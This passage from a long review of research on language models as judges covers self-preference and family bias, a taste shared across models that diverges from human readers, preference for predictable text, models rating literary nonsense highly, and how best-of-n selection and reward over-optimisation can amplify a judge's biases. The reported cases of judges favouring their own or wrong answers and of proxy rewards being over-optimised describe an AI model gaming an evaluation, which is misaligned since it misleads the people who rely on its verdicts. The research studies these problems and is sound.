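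All five models chose GPT-4's product texts over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models' shared preference for these texts was therefore 41 to 59 percentage points stronger than people's, while any extra preference for a model's own text was probably no more than four points. The test would have detected an average effect of five points 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. Rates near 95% also leave little room for an extra preference, but a version of the analysis that allows for this found nothing significant either.

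A single model's result can also be misleading about whether it favours its own work. Overall, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product texts 19.5 points less often than the other four judges did, but it chose them 1.9 points more often among verdicts that didn't depend on the order in which the texts were shown. Order decided 72% of Llama's verdicts on its own texts, compared with 26% of the other judges' verdicts on them, and this pulled Llama's overall score towards 50%.

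Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer affects its business. If models share a taste, a company can write one product description to suit them all. The counts are public, so anyone can check the analysis. The models' age is a more serious limitation. They include GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and none dates from after 2024.

The Oogiri jokes allow a rough check on newer models and on a task that depends more on taste, because GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all both wrote and judged answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models gave their own answers an average of 3.03 and each other's 2.97. They also rated the AI answers 0.15 points above the average human ones, whereas people rated them 0.27 points below. Three models are too few for a significance test, but here too the models' shared difference from people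 is several times larger than their extra preference for their own work.

Other results support the idea that models share a taste. The Llama judge that gave AI stories nearly full marks had written none of them. Żatuchin also cites Wu and colleagues' study of web content, in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about 80% of the rules that described their preferences. But the shared taste isn't universal, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave human film plots higher scores than AI ones.

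### Some models do seem to favour themselves

Strong biases in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, about a third of them for a piece of writing. To keep quality constant, they paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both were by other models.

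Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most, by 23 points, but the average over all 20 models was less than two points. Żatuchin's average of two points could likewise include a model or two with a real self-preference.

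However, part of LongCat's 31 points may reflect a taste it shares with other models. The subtraction accounts for how often LongCat picks a typical rival's answer, but not for how much other judges like LongCat's answers. If most models liked them more than GPT-5 and Gemini did, LongCat would seem to favour itself just by agreeing with the majority. Żatuchin's method avoids this problem by comparing each model's verdict on its own text with four other models' verdicts on the same text.

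*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made a similar adjustment on a creative task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose the 20 most useful ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times. The models wrote nothing, so no judge could recognise its own prose, but a simple classifier could still tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

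The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told their source. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of 0.003 points among eight of the judges. They had excluded the other two because they barely told the selections apart; at least 81% of their ratings for each quality fell on two neighbouring scores. Including them raised the figure to 0.18 points, though another analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no reliable self-preference among all ten.

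### What a label or a family resemblance can do

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that each selection was either their own or another language model's, and half of these labels were false. The judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when labelled "own" than when labelled "other", regardless of their true source. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above those for unlabelled work and the "other" label lowered scores below them.

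The effect also appeared when the ten models judged research proposals, but it was smaller and varied with the question they were asked. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Chae and colleagues did not compare these scores with scores from people, so the experiments don't show which label makes a judge more accurate.

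These results help explain why the evidence on self-preference seems contradictory. A judge can show no preference for its own work when nothing indicates who wrote it, and still favour any text labelled as its own. Recognising its own style could have the same effect as a label, as Panickssery and colleagues suspected, but only if the judge can recognise that style reliably. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time in their study, it almost never identified a summary as its own, even when it had written it. For a fair comparison, developers should therefore remove authors' names and avoid telling the judge that a draft is its own.

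Removing names won't stop a judge from favouring the work of other models in its family. Żatuchin cites two studies in which no model scored its own output. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from four families of open models favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues, who used physicians' verdicts on medical answers as the standard, found that GPT and Gemma judges also favoured their own families, one by 6.6 points and the other by 11.5. Models from one developer often have similar training, so a family preference may be a stronger form of the taste that all models share. The data from Laurito and colleagues are a weak test of this, because they include only two models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither showed any sign of favouring the other.

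Someone comparing a GPT model with a Gemma model should therefore use a judge from a third family. In a comparison between a model and a human writer, even a judge from another family may favour the model.

### Are better writers better judges?

If the models that write best also judge best, many of their votes for themselves will be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern on questions with checkable answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis covered the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that answered better also judged better, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in coding. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on a mathematics problem, it was right 97% of the time.

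The test itself produces part of this pattern, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A model that always chose its own answer would be right whenever that answer was right, so its judging score would rise with its skill at answering, even if it never compared the two answers. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this. When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions.

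A fairer test has each judge compare or mark only other models' answers. In the 2024 trivia study, the judges did this, and the link between answering well and marking well was weaker. GPT-4 was best at both, but PaLM-2 marked more accurately than GPT-3.5 despite answering fewer questions correctly.

Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the same patterns of self-preference in subjective work, because these patterns come from the model and its training, whatever the task. They also point out that subjective work often has parts that can be checked, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. They did not test either argument.

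The link between answering and judging is probably weaker for jokes and stories. A model that can solve an equation can check other answers against its own solution, but a model that has written a good joke can't check someone else's joke against it in the same way. Of the three models in the Oogiri study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers people liked best but was the worst at telling good answers from bad. For research ideas, though, where soundness counts as well as novelty, stronger judges agreed more closely with experts.

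## Why do model judges reward qualities that readers do not?

There are several possible reasons why models seem to share a taste that differs from people's. Some researchers think judges favour text that they find easy to predict, while others think judges learned their preferences from human raters. Judges may also respond to surface signs of quality, such as literary vocabulary, without checking whether a text makes sense. The question they are asked may also be a problem, since "which is better?" doesn't specify whose taste should count. Several of these causes could operate at once, and the evidence for them is uneven.

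### Text that is easy to predict

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its surprise at a text of T tokens is the average

s = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token | everything before it)

measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. *Perplexity*, the more common measure, is e^s. If a model gave every token of a story a probability of 1/8, its surprise would be about 2.08 nats and the perplexity would be 8. Predictable text has low perplexity.

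Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model judges favour low-perplexity text, which is text they find easy to predict, more than people do. They took 33,000 chatbot conversations, each with two answers and a human vote, grouped them by the difference in perplexity between the answers, and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six small open models favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1. For most judges, the preference was about as strong when another model had written the answer. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, because a model usually finds its own writing the easiest to predict.

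They could not test this on GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. GPT-4's score of 0.52 is the difference between how often it agreed with people when they preferred its answer (94.5%) and when they preferred the rival's (42.5%). But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of all these pairs and GPT-4 chose it in 90%, so despite the high score, it chose its own answer only about two percentage points more often than people did.

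Wataoka and colleagues give an example of GPT-4's bias that has more to do with style than with predictability. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. They suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow the policies it has learned.

Other tests also leave room for causes besides familiarity. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in English and Chinese. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in its preferences. The judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the quarter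 of answers that each judge found most predictable. Judges still favoured their own, with a ratio of 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on medical questions, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Other causes therefore have much more to explain on coding problems than on medical questions.

All of this evidence is correlational. Clear, grammatical text is both easier to predict and better than garbled text, and a judge that overvalues stock phrases or a standard layout would also seem to overvalue predictability.

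### What human raters may have taught

Developers train models on people's choices between answers, so a judge's taste for the familiar could have come from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency in human raters *typicality bias*. They connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before and things that are easy to process. Their model of a rater's reward r for answer y to prompt x is

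r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the answer's probability under a raw language model, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters give extra credit to typical text.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which raw model was used to measure typicality. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

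Two correct answers can still differ in quality, though. The better organised one may be both more typical and more helpful, so α probably reflects some real merit. In a second test, five raw models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. The effect was weakest on summaries rated by people, at 52 to 56%, and GPT-4 labelled one of the other datasets. None of the datasets was designed to test taste in fiction.

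Even a small bias can narrow what a model writes. Standard preference training rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from the raw model, with a strength β. The best solution is then

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If the raw model produces one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, and α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained model produces the common joke four times as often. If α is twice β, it produces that joke eight times as often. The measured α of 0.57 can't go directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Narrowing also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match,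 depending on the dataset.

Typicality bias is a better explanation for why models repeat themselves than for why judges disagree with readers. If people like familiar text, a judge that has learned their taste should agree with them. Disagreement arises only if the judge exaggerates that taste, as Wataoka and colleagues' results suggest, or if the raters differ from the eventual readers. For example, a rater who sees one story about a lighthouse keeper may like it, while an editor who has read forty of them does not. The HelpSteer data can't be used to test this.

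### Following two models through training

If preference training makes judges favour predictable writing, they should favour it more as training proceeds. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, the two small model families whose judges they had also tested on scrambled stories. Both families have public copies of the model from each stage of training. The raw model first goes through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which it imitates example answers, and then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

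All seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, one of which asked for a story about the last phone call ever made. To measure how predictable the stories were, the researchers used the raw model of the other family as the reader. Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. The researchers modelled the probability p of choosing a story as

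p = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

so that b shows the effect of predictability when length is held constant.

The table gives b as a shift towards the more predictable story, in percentage points per nat. The last column converts c into the shift towards a story twice as long, assuming natural logarithms.

| Version | Surprise at its stories | Shift towards the predictable story, asked which is "better" | Shift towards the longer story, asked which is "more creative" |
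|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 1.92 nats | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-2, SFT | 9.2% lower | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| OLMo-2, DPO | 7.0% lower | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Zephyr, raw | 2.11 nats | −2.4 | 8.4 |
| Zephyr, SFT | 24.9% lower | −2.3 | 9.1 |
| Zephyr, DPO | 24.0% lower | −7.6 | 14.0 |

Training made the writing more predictable. For Zephyr, perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9, and almost all of the drop came at the SFT stage, before any training on preferences. Each family's stories also became more familiar to its fully trained model between the SFT and DPO stages. Much of this familiarity came from a general chatbot style, because largely the same stories were familiar to the other family's trained model (correlations of 0.68 and 0.80).

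The judges changed much less. Between the raw and final versions, OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories grew by 1.2 points per nat, or about half a point on the average pair it judged, which differed by 0.4 nats. Zephyr's estimates moved in the opposite direction. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a modest change. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit on growth, with 95% confidence, at 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. They calculated these limits after seeing the main results, and warn that they may be too low because they rest on so few prompts.

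Another weakness of the design is that every pair compared stories from different training stages, and stories from later stages were more predictable. A judge that disliked predictability but liked other features of the later stories could therefore seem indifferent to predictability. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, some of OLMo-2's estimates changed sign, so they make no claim about which way the judges lean.

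They then tried to build fairer pairs from a single version of Zephyr. Asking it for a story it would give a probability below 10% made no measurable difference, perhaps because it turned to apocalypses and hidden rooms, which are common in such stories. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, added 0.77 nats of surprise but damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line says the river has not existed for centuries. Choosing naturally less predictable stories added only 0.18 nats, and two of the four the researchers read were incoherent.

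Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six pairs. Eight pairs are too few to establish a general rule, particularly as four were chosen for being extreme. But they show why a judge's preference for predictable stories isn't necessarily a bias. If a story is hard to predict because it contradicts itself, readers will dislike it too.

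### From small judges to large ones

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much the preference for predictable stories grew during post-training, not how strong it was beforehand. OLMo-2's raw model already leaned towards predictable stories, the only one of the seven estimates under "better" that clearly differed from zero. A large model could likewise acquire such a preference from its original training on text. Wataoka and colleagues compared finished models with people, so both sets of results can be right.

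The figures suggest that predictability alone is too weak to explain the largest gaps between models and people. OLMo-2's initial lean toward predictable text, plus the largest increase the data allow, comes to about 12 points per nat. The widest pairs differed by less than one nat, so predictability would account for no more than about 12 points. When models and people compared GPT-4's product descriptions with human ones, their preferences differed by 53 points. Comparing the two figures is only a rough check because the models and texts were different, and a large model may be more sensitive to predictability than these small ones.

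The trained judges failed on scrambled text when the question said "more creative", but not when it said "better". Zephyr's SFT version, the judge that confidently chose the scrambled words, put 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it had not misunderstood the format. Putting the question in the chat format the models were trained on made no real difference for the two SFT judges. A single word in the question can therefore make a small judge's verdict worthless. This finding is harder to extend to large models, because the study did not include one in this test.

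### Surface signs of quality

These judges did become more sensitive to length and position. When asked which story was more creative, both families increasingly chose the longer one. When asked which was better, Zephyr favoured longer stories more after training, but OLMo-2 favoured shorter ones more. OLMo-2 also became more sensitive to the order of the stories. When it judged which of two stories was more creative, swapping their order changed its probabilities by an average of 37 points after training, up from 15.

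Literary vocabulary may be another such sign. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story in The Star about research from March 2026, describes experiments by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

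He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. They also gave high ratings to the most extreme versions, which were close to meaningless. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of the argument.

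Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain these results. Strings of unrelated jargon should be hard to predict, so a judge that preferred low perplexity would score them lower. A more natural explanation is that the models associate certain words and images with serious literature and score writing higher for using them, whether or not the sentence means anything. The two explanations could overlap, because a model trained on a lot of ornate prose may find "void" and "hum" more predictable in such a passage than a reader would. Measuring the perplexity of Heilig's sentences would help show whether familiarity contributes.

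Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The model could also have learned them from public discussion of the experiment. A judge that recognises particular phrases may still reward other nonsense, so a repeat of the test needs new sentences.

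Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment but doubted that people are very different. Shevlin expects almost any form of intelligence to have biases and blind spots. People's ratings do depend on more than the text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes research in which readers found identical articles less meaningful and trustworthy when told a machine had written them.

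AFP reports no human ratings of Heilig's sentences, so the experiment can't show whether people would be fooled too. The Japanese comedy study offers a partial comparison, in which GPT-4.1 rated answers taken from other prompts as much more relevant than people did. People may well have similar weaknesses, but in that study they were better at noticing that the answers made no sense. Shevlin points out that anyone could exploit the models' weakness where people rarely check a model's work, such as at academic journals that use models to review submissions.

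### Whose taste the question leaves out

When readers want different things, the question of which text is better has no single answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with many acceptable answers, such as requests for ideas. They also gathered 31,250 human ratings and comparisons, with 25 people judging each example. Model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

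Part of this may be statistical. The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of one fifth of their standard deviation. If half the raters give an answer 3 and half give it 4, the standard error is 0.1, but if half give it 1 and half give it 5, it is 0.4. A judge would seem less accurate on the second answer even if it estimated both averages equally well. More raters would reduce this error, but a judge that correctly gave the second answer an average of 3 would still not match any rater's opinion.

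Jiang and colleagues also found that a single model often repeats itself and that different models give very similar answers. Similar training could explain both these similar answers and the models' shared taste as judges. If so, adding a second model as a judge helps less than it seems to, because its judgments may fail to reflect the preferences of the same minority of readers.

GPT-4o did no better at choosing cartoon captions when told to judge as the *New Yorker*'s readers would, which suggests that the missing audience is not the main cause. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) shows how badly a model can imitate an audience. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic answered a music survey in place of real respondents, and the study compared the share who liked each of 17 genres with the share among real people. OpenAI's model overestimated the share for 10 genres, Anthropic's for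 13 and DeepSeek's for 14. The largest error was for folk music, where the share was 64 percentage points higher among OpenAI's simulated respondents than among real people.

Stating a preference for a genre is different from judging a work, but a model judge that imitates an audience has to predict what that audience dislikes.

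## When does picking the best of several drafts help, and when does it amplify bias?

A judge that agrees with readers only slightly more often than chance can still improve a model's output by choosing among several drafts. The improvement depends on the number of drafts, how much they differ and what else affects the judge's score. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of each effect.

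### What a choice can gain

Suppose a model writes n drafts of a story and their quality follows a bell curve. We measure quality in standard deviations from the average draft, so a draft at +1 is better than about 84% of the model's drafts. Suppose also that the judge's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with quality. A draft that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of r × s.

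Best-of-n keeps the draft with the highest score. Let m_n be the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The chosen draft is then better than the average one by

gain = r · m_n

A perfect judge has an r of 1 and gains m_n, so r is also the share of the possible gain that a judge captures.

Most studies report pairwise accuracy, a, instead of r. The judge is right about a pair when the draft with the higher score is also the better one. The difference in score and the difference in quality also have a correlation of r, and for bell curves they point the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Setting this equal to a and solving for r gives

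r = sin(π(a − 0.5))

The table shows the expected gain, in standard deviations, for judges of different accuracy.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Gain from 4 drafts | Gain from 16 drafts | Gain from 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 74% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

GPT-5.2 was 52.7% accurate at judging pairs of creative-writing samples, and Fable 5 was 60% accurate on research proposals. If they were as accurate when choosing among 16 drafts, GPT-5.2's pick would be 0.15 standard deviations above average, which is better than 56% of the pool. Fable 5's pick would be 0.55 above average, better than 71% of the pool. A judge with 74% accuracy would pick a draft better than 89% of the pool.

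Improving the judge usually helps more than adding drafts. A judge with 74% accuracy gains as much from 4 drafts as one with 60% accuracy gains from about 50. A perfect judge would gain as much from 2 drafts as the 60% judge gains from 16.

### Why drafts from one model are harder to choose between

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark probably overstates how accurately it can choose among one model's drafts. WritingPreferenceBench, for example, drew on 20 models and left out close calls, while eight drafts of the same toast by one model will often be much closer in quality.

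Suppose a judge's score is the draft's quality plus a random error, and the judge picks the better text in 74% of benchmark pairs. If one model's drafts vary half as much in quality as the benchmark texts, and the errors stay the same size, the judge's accuracy falls to 64%. The gain from picking the judge's top-scored draft out of 16 falls from 1.21 to 0.38 standard deviations of benchmark quality, because the judge is less accurate and the drafts differ less in quality.

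Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem on 5,000 chatbot questions with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from questions where all four answers were good or all four were bad, and identifying those questions doesn't help choose among their answers.

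Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the questions.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a question | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

According to the formula, the share captured should equal the correlation within a question. For all five judges, the two are within six percentage points of each other, so the simple model works well here. However, the reference scores came with the dataset, and no one checked the picks with new human readers. The four answers also came from Llama models that differed in size and instructions, so they probably varied more than drafts from a single model would.

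Landesberg ran a small trial with four drafts from the same model, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the standard. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the standard overall but only 0.29 within a question, and its picks captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. With just 24 questions in the trial, the 2.2% may be partly bad luck.

Ties make these problems worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In a sample of 500 questions, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of them, which left the final choice to chance. When there were two answers to choose from, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share captured from 21% to 61%. With four answers, direct comparison did worse than scoring for both judges tested, although those tests covered no more than 100 questions.

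Generating more drafts also helps less when the drafts repeat each other. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each research topic, but only about 200 (5%) remained after they removed near-duplicates. A perfect judge picking the best of 4,000 independent drafts could expect it to be about 3.6 standard deviations better than the average draft, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200.

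### When the score also rewards a house style

The formula gives the gain in anything the judge's score correlates with, whether or not readers want it. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.3 with craft and 0.6 with a house style, such as the polished, familiar wording that many models share. Assume that craft and style are unrelated. Choosing from 16 drafts then changes the average as follows:

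craft: 0.3 × 1.77 = +0.53

style: 0.6 × 1.77 = +1.06

The chosen drafts are better written, but their style has shifted twice as far. Whether readers are better off depends on how much they mind the style. If the value of a draft to readers is its craft minus 0.6 times its style, the change in value is

0.53 − 0.6 × 1.06 ≈ −0.11

Readers would have been slightly better off with a random draft. If they minded the style half as much, with a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.6, selection would raise value by 0.21. Selection breaks even with a random draft at a weight of 0.5.

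In this model, selection lowers value only if the judge's score correlates negatively with value, which means the judge picks the draft readers prefer in fewer than half of pairs. The judge's accuracy is about 48% with a weight of 0.6 and about 54% with a weight of 0.3. One can therefore check for this harm by testing the judge on pairs from the pool it will choose from.

The same test won't reveal a drift in style. The 54% judge improves the average draft, but it shifts the style by 1.06 standard deviations, as much as the 48% judge does. Nearly nine in ten of its picks have more of the house style than the average draft, and the style varies about 14% less among the picks than among all the drafts. One reader of one story may not notice, but a magazine that chose every story this way would become more uniform. The effect extends beyond a single magazine if many people use the same judge.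 Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, point out that people who rely on one model to propose and rank ideas will tend to select for the same things.

Picking the best of several drafts can't amplify a model's house style much if every draft already has it to the same degree. The risk is greater when people and models both contribute drafts. For example, a model choosing between the human and GPT-4 product descriptions that Żatuchin reanalysed would usually pick the one that fewer people liked.

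In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to choose the better research idea in each of 100 pairs. Half the pairs contained two AI ideas, and the other half contained one human idea and one AI idea. PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, agreed with the experts on 78% of the all-AI pairs but only 12% of the mixed pairs. It would probably help choose among AI ideas but do harm when the pool included human ideas. All eight general-purpose reward models scored below 50% on the mixed pairs. The larger zero-shot judges did not have this problem, with GPT-5.5 scoring 79%, so a strong bias towards AI text isn't inevitable.

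Written criteria can cause a similar drift. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting which texts people reward. The first used only criteria that could be put into words or checked by a program. The second also learned directly from the texts and people's past choices. From groups of stories that people had written and voted on, the second method picked the readers' favourite more often, by 6 percentage points. When the two methods picked different stories and one of them was the readers' favourite, the second method was right about three times in five.

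Spangher and colleagues then applied both judges to more than 7,000 stories by models. The criteria-based judge favoured rising tension, a clear payoff and dialogue, while the other favoured rhythm, subtext and a distinctive voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the first chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the second chose a first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's favourite about tenth out of 22. The choice of judge changed which story was selected, but no readers compared these stories, so we don't know which was better.

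### How far selection can go before it backfires

In the normal model, more drafts always improve the result if the judge is better than chance. But with real judges, selecting too strongly on an imperfect score can eventually make the results worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

To compare different amounts of selection, researchers measure how far it moves a model's output from what the model would normally write. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes the chosen text. For best-of-n, it follows from the judge's ranking alone. Let u be the share of the model's possible drafts that score lower than a given draft. For a random draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n drafts, its density is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence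 is therefore

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if no two drafts have the same score. Ties and duplicate drafts make the real divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper limit. It gives 0.64 for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000. The divergence therefore grows slowly with the number of drafts, only about tripling from 16 drafts to 1,000.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). For 16 drafts, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, just above the 1.77 that a perfect judge achieves. The same limit applies to any other feature that follows a bell curve, including a house style, so a single round of best-of-16 can do only limited harm, though repeated rounds can do more.

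Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the harm. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to choose among up to 60,000 answers, and checked what happened to the gold reward. It rose at first and then fell, approximately following

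R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α reflects how useful the smaller model's score is at first, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the reward peaked at 16 drafts, it would take about 4,000 to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better results.

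Random errors can't explain the fall in quality, because if a score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher score always raises expected quality. But only a fraction of the rise in score is real improvement. That fraction is r², where r is the correlation between score and quality. For a judge with 60% accuracy it is less than 10%, so the judge's own score for the winning draft will greatly exaggerate the improvement.

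Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because a rule that works for ordinary answers fails for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may usually be better because they contain more information, but an answer chosen from thousands for its length may just be padded. Literary vocabulary could work the same way. A few striking images may improve a story, but the far-fetched sentences that GPT models rated highly made almost no sense.

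A small change to the earlier example reproduces this pattern. The judge stays the same, but readers now dislike drafts that depart from the usual style in either direction, so value is craft minus half the square of style. The gain in value is 0.17 with 2 drafts, 0.21 with 4, 0.10 with 16 and −0.23 with 100. The judge is right on nearly 60% of random pairs, so it would have looked safe in a pairwise test. If a judge will choose from 100 drafts, its test therefore has to include some of the drafts it picks from sets of 100.

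Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with a more recent 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and studied how the best possible gain depends on the amount of training data. When data is the limit, this gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand to a million would raise it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that optimising a reward closely resembles choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, which supports using the normal model for moderate amounts of selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even when developers trained a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and correcting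 for length did not prevent it.

All these studies used a model's verdicts in place of people's. The gold reward model may share some of the smaller models' biases, and if so, the measured fall would underestimate the harm to readers. Selection probably also starts to hurt at a different number of drafts for fiction than for chatbot answers, and these experiments can't be used to predict that number.

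### What happens when a model picks in practice

Most experiments on selection either use another model in place of readers or compare a model's pick with just one baseline, a random draft or a person's pick.

*LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the best of three answers, as chosen by the model that wrote them, with a single answer written by taking the most probable word at each step. The table shows results on two sets of open-ended chatbot requests, scored by GPT-4. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and AlpacaEval scores are the percentage of contests won against GPT-4-turbo.

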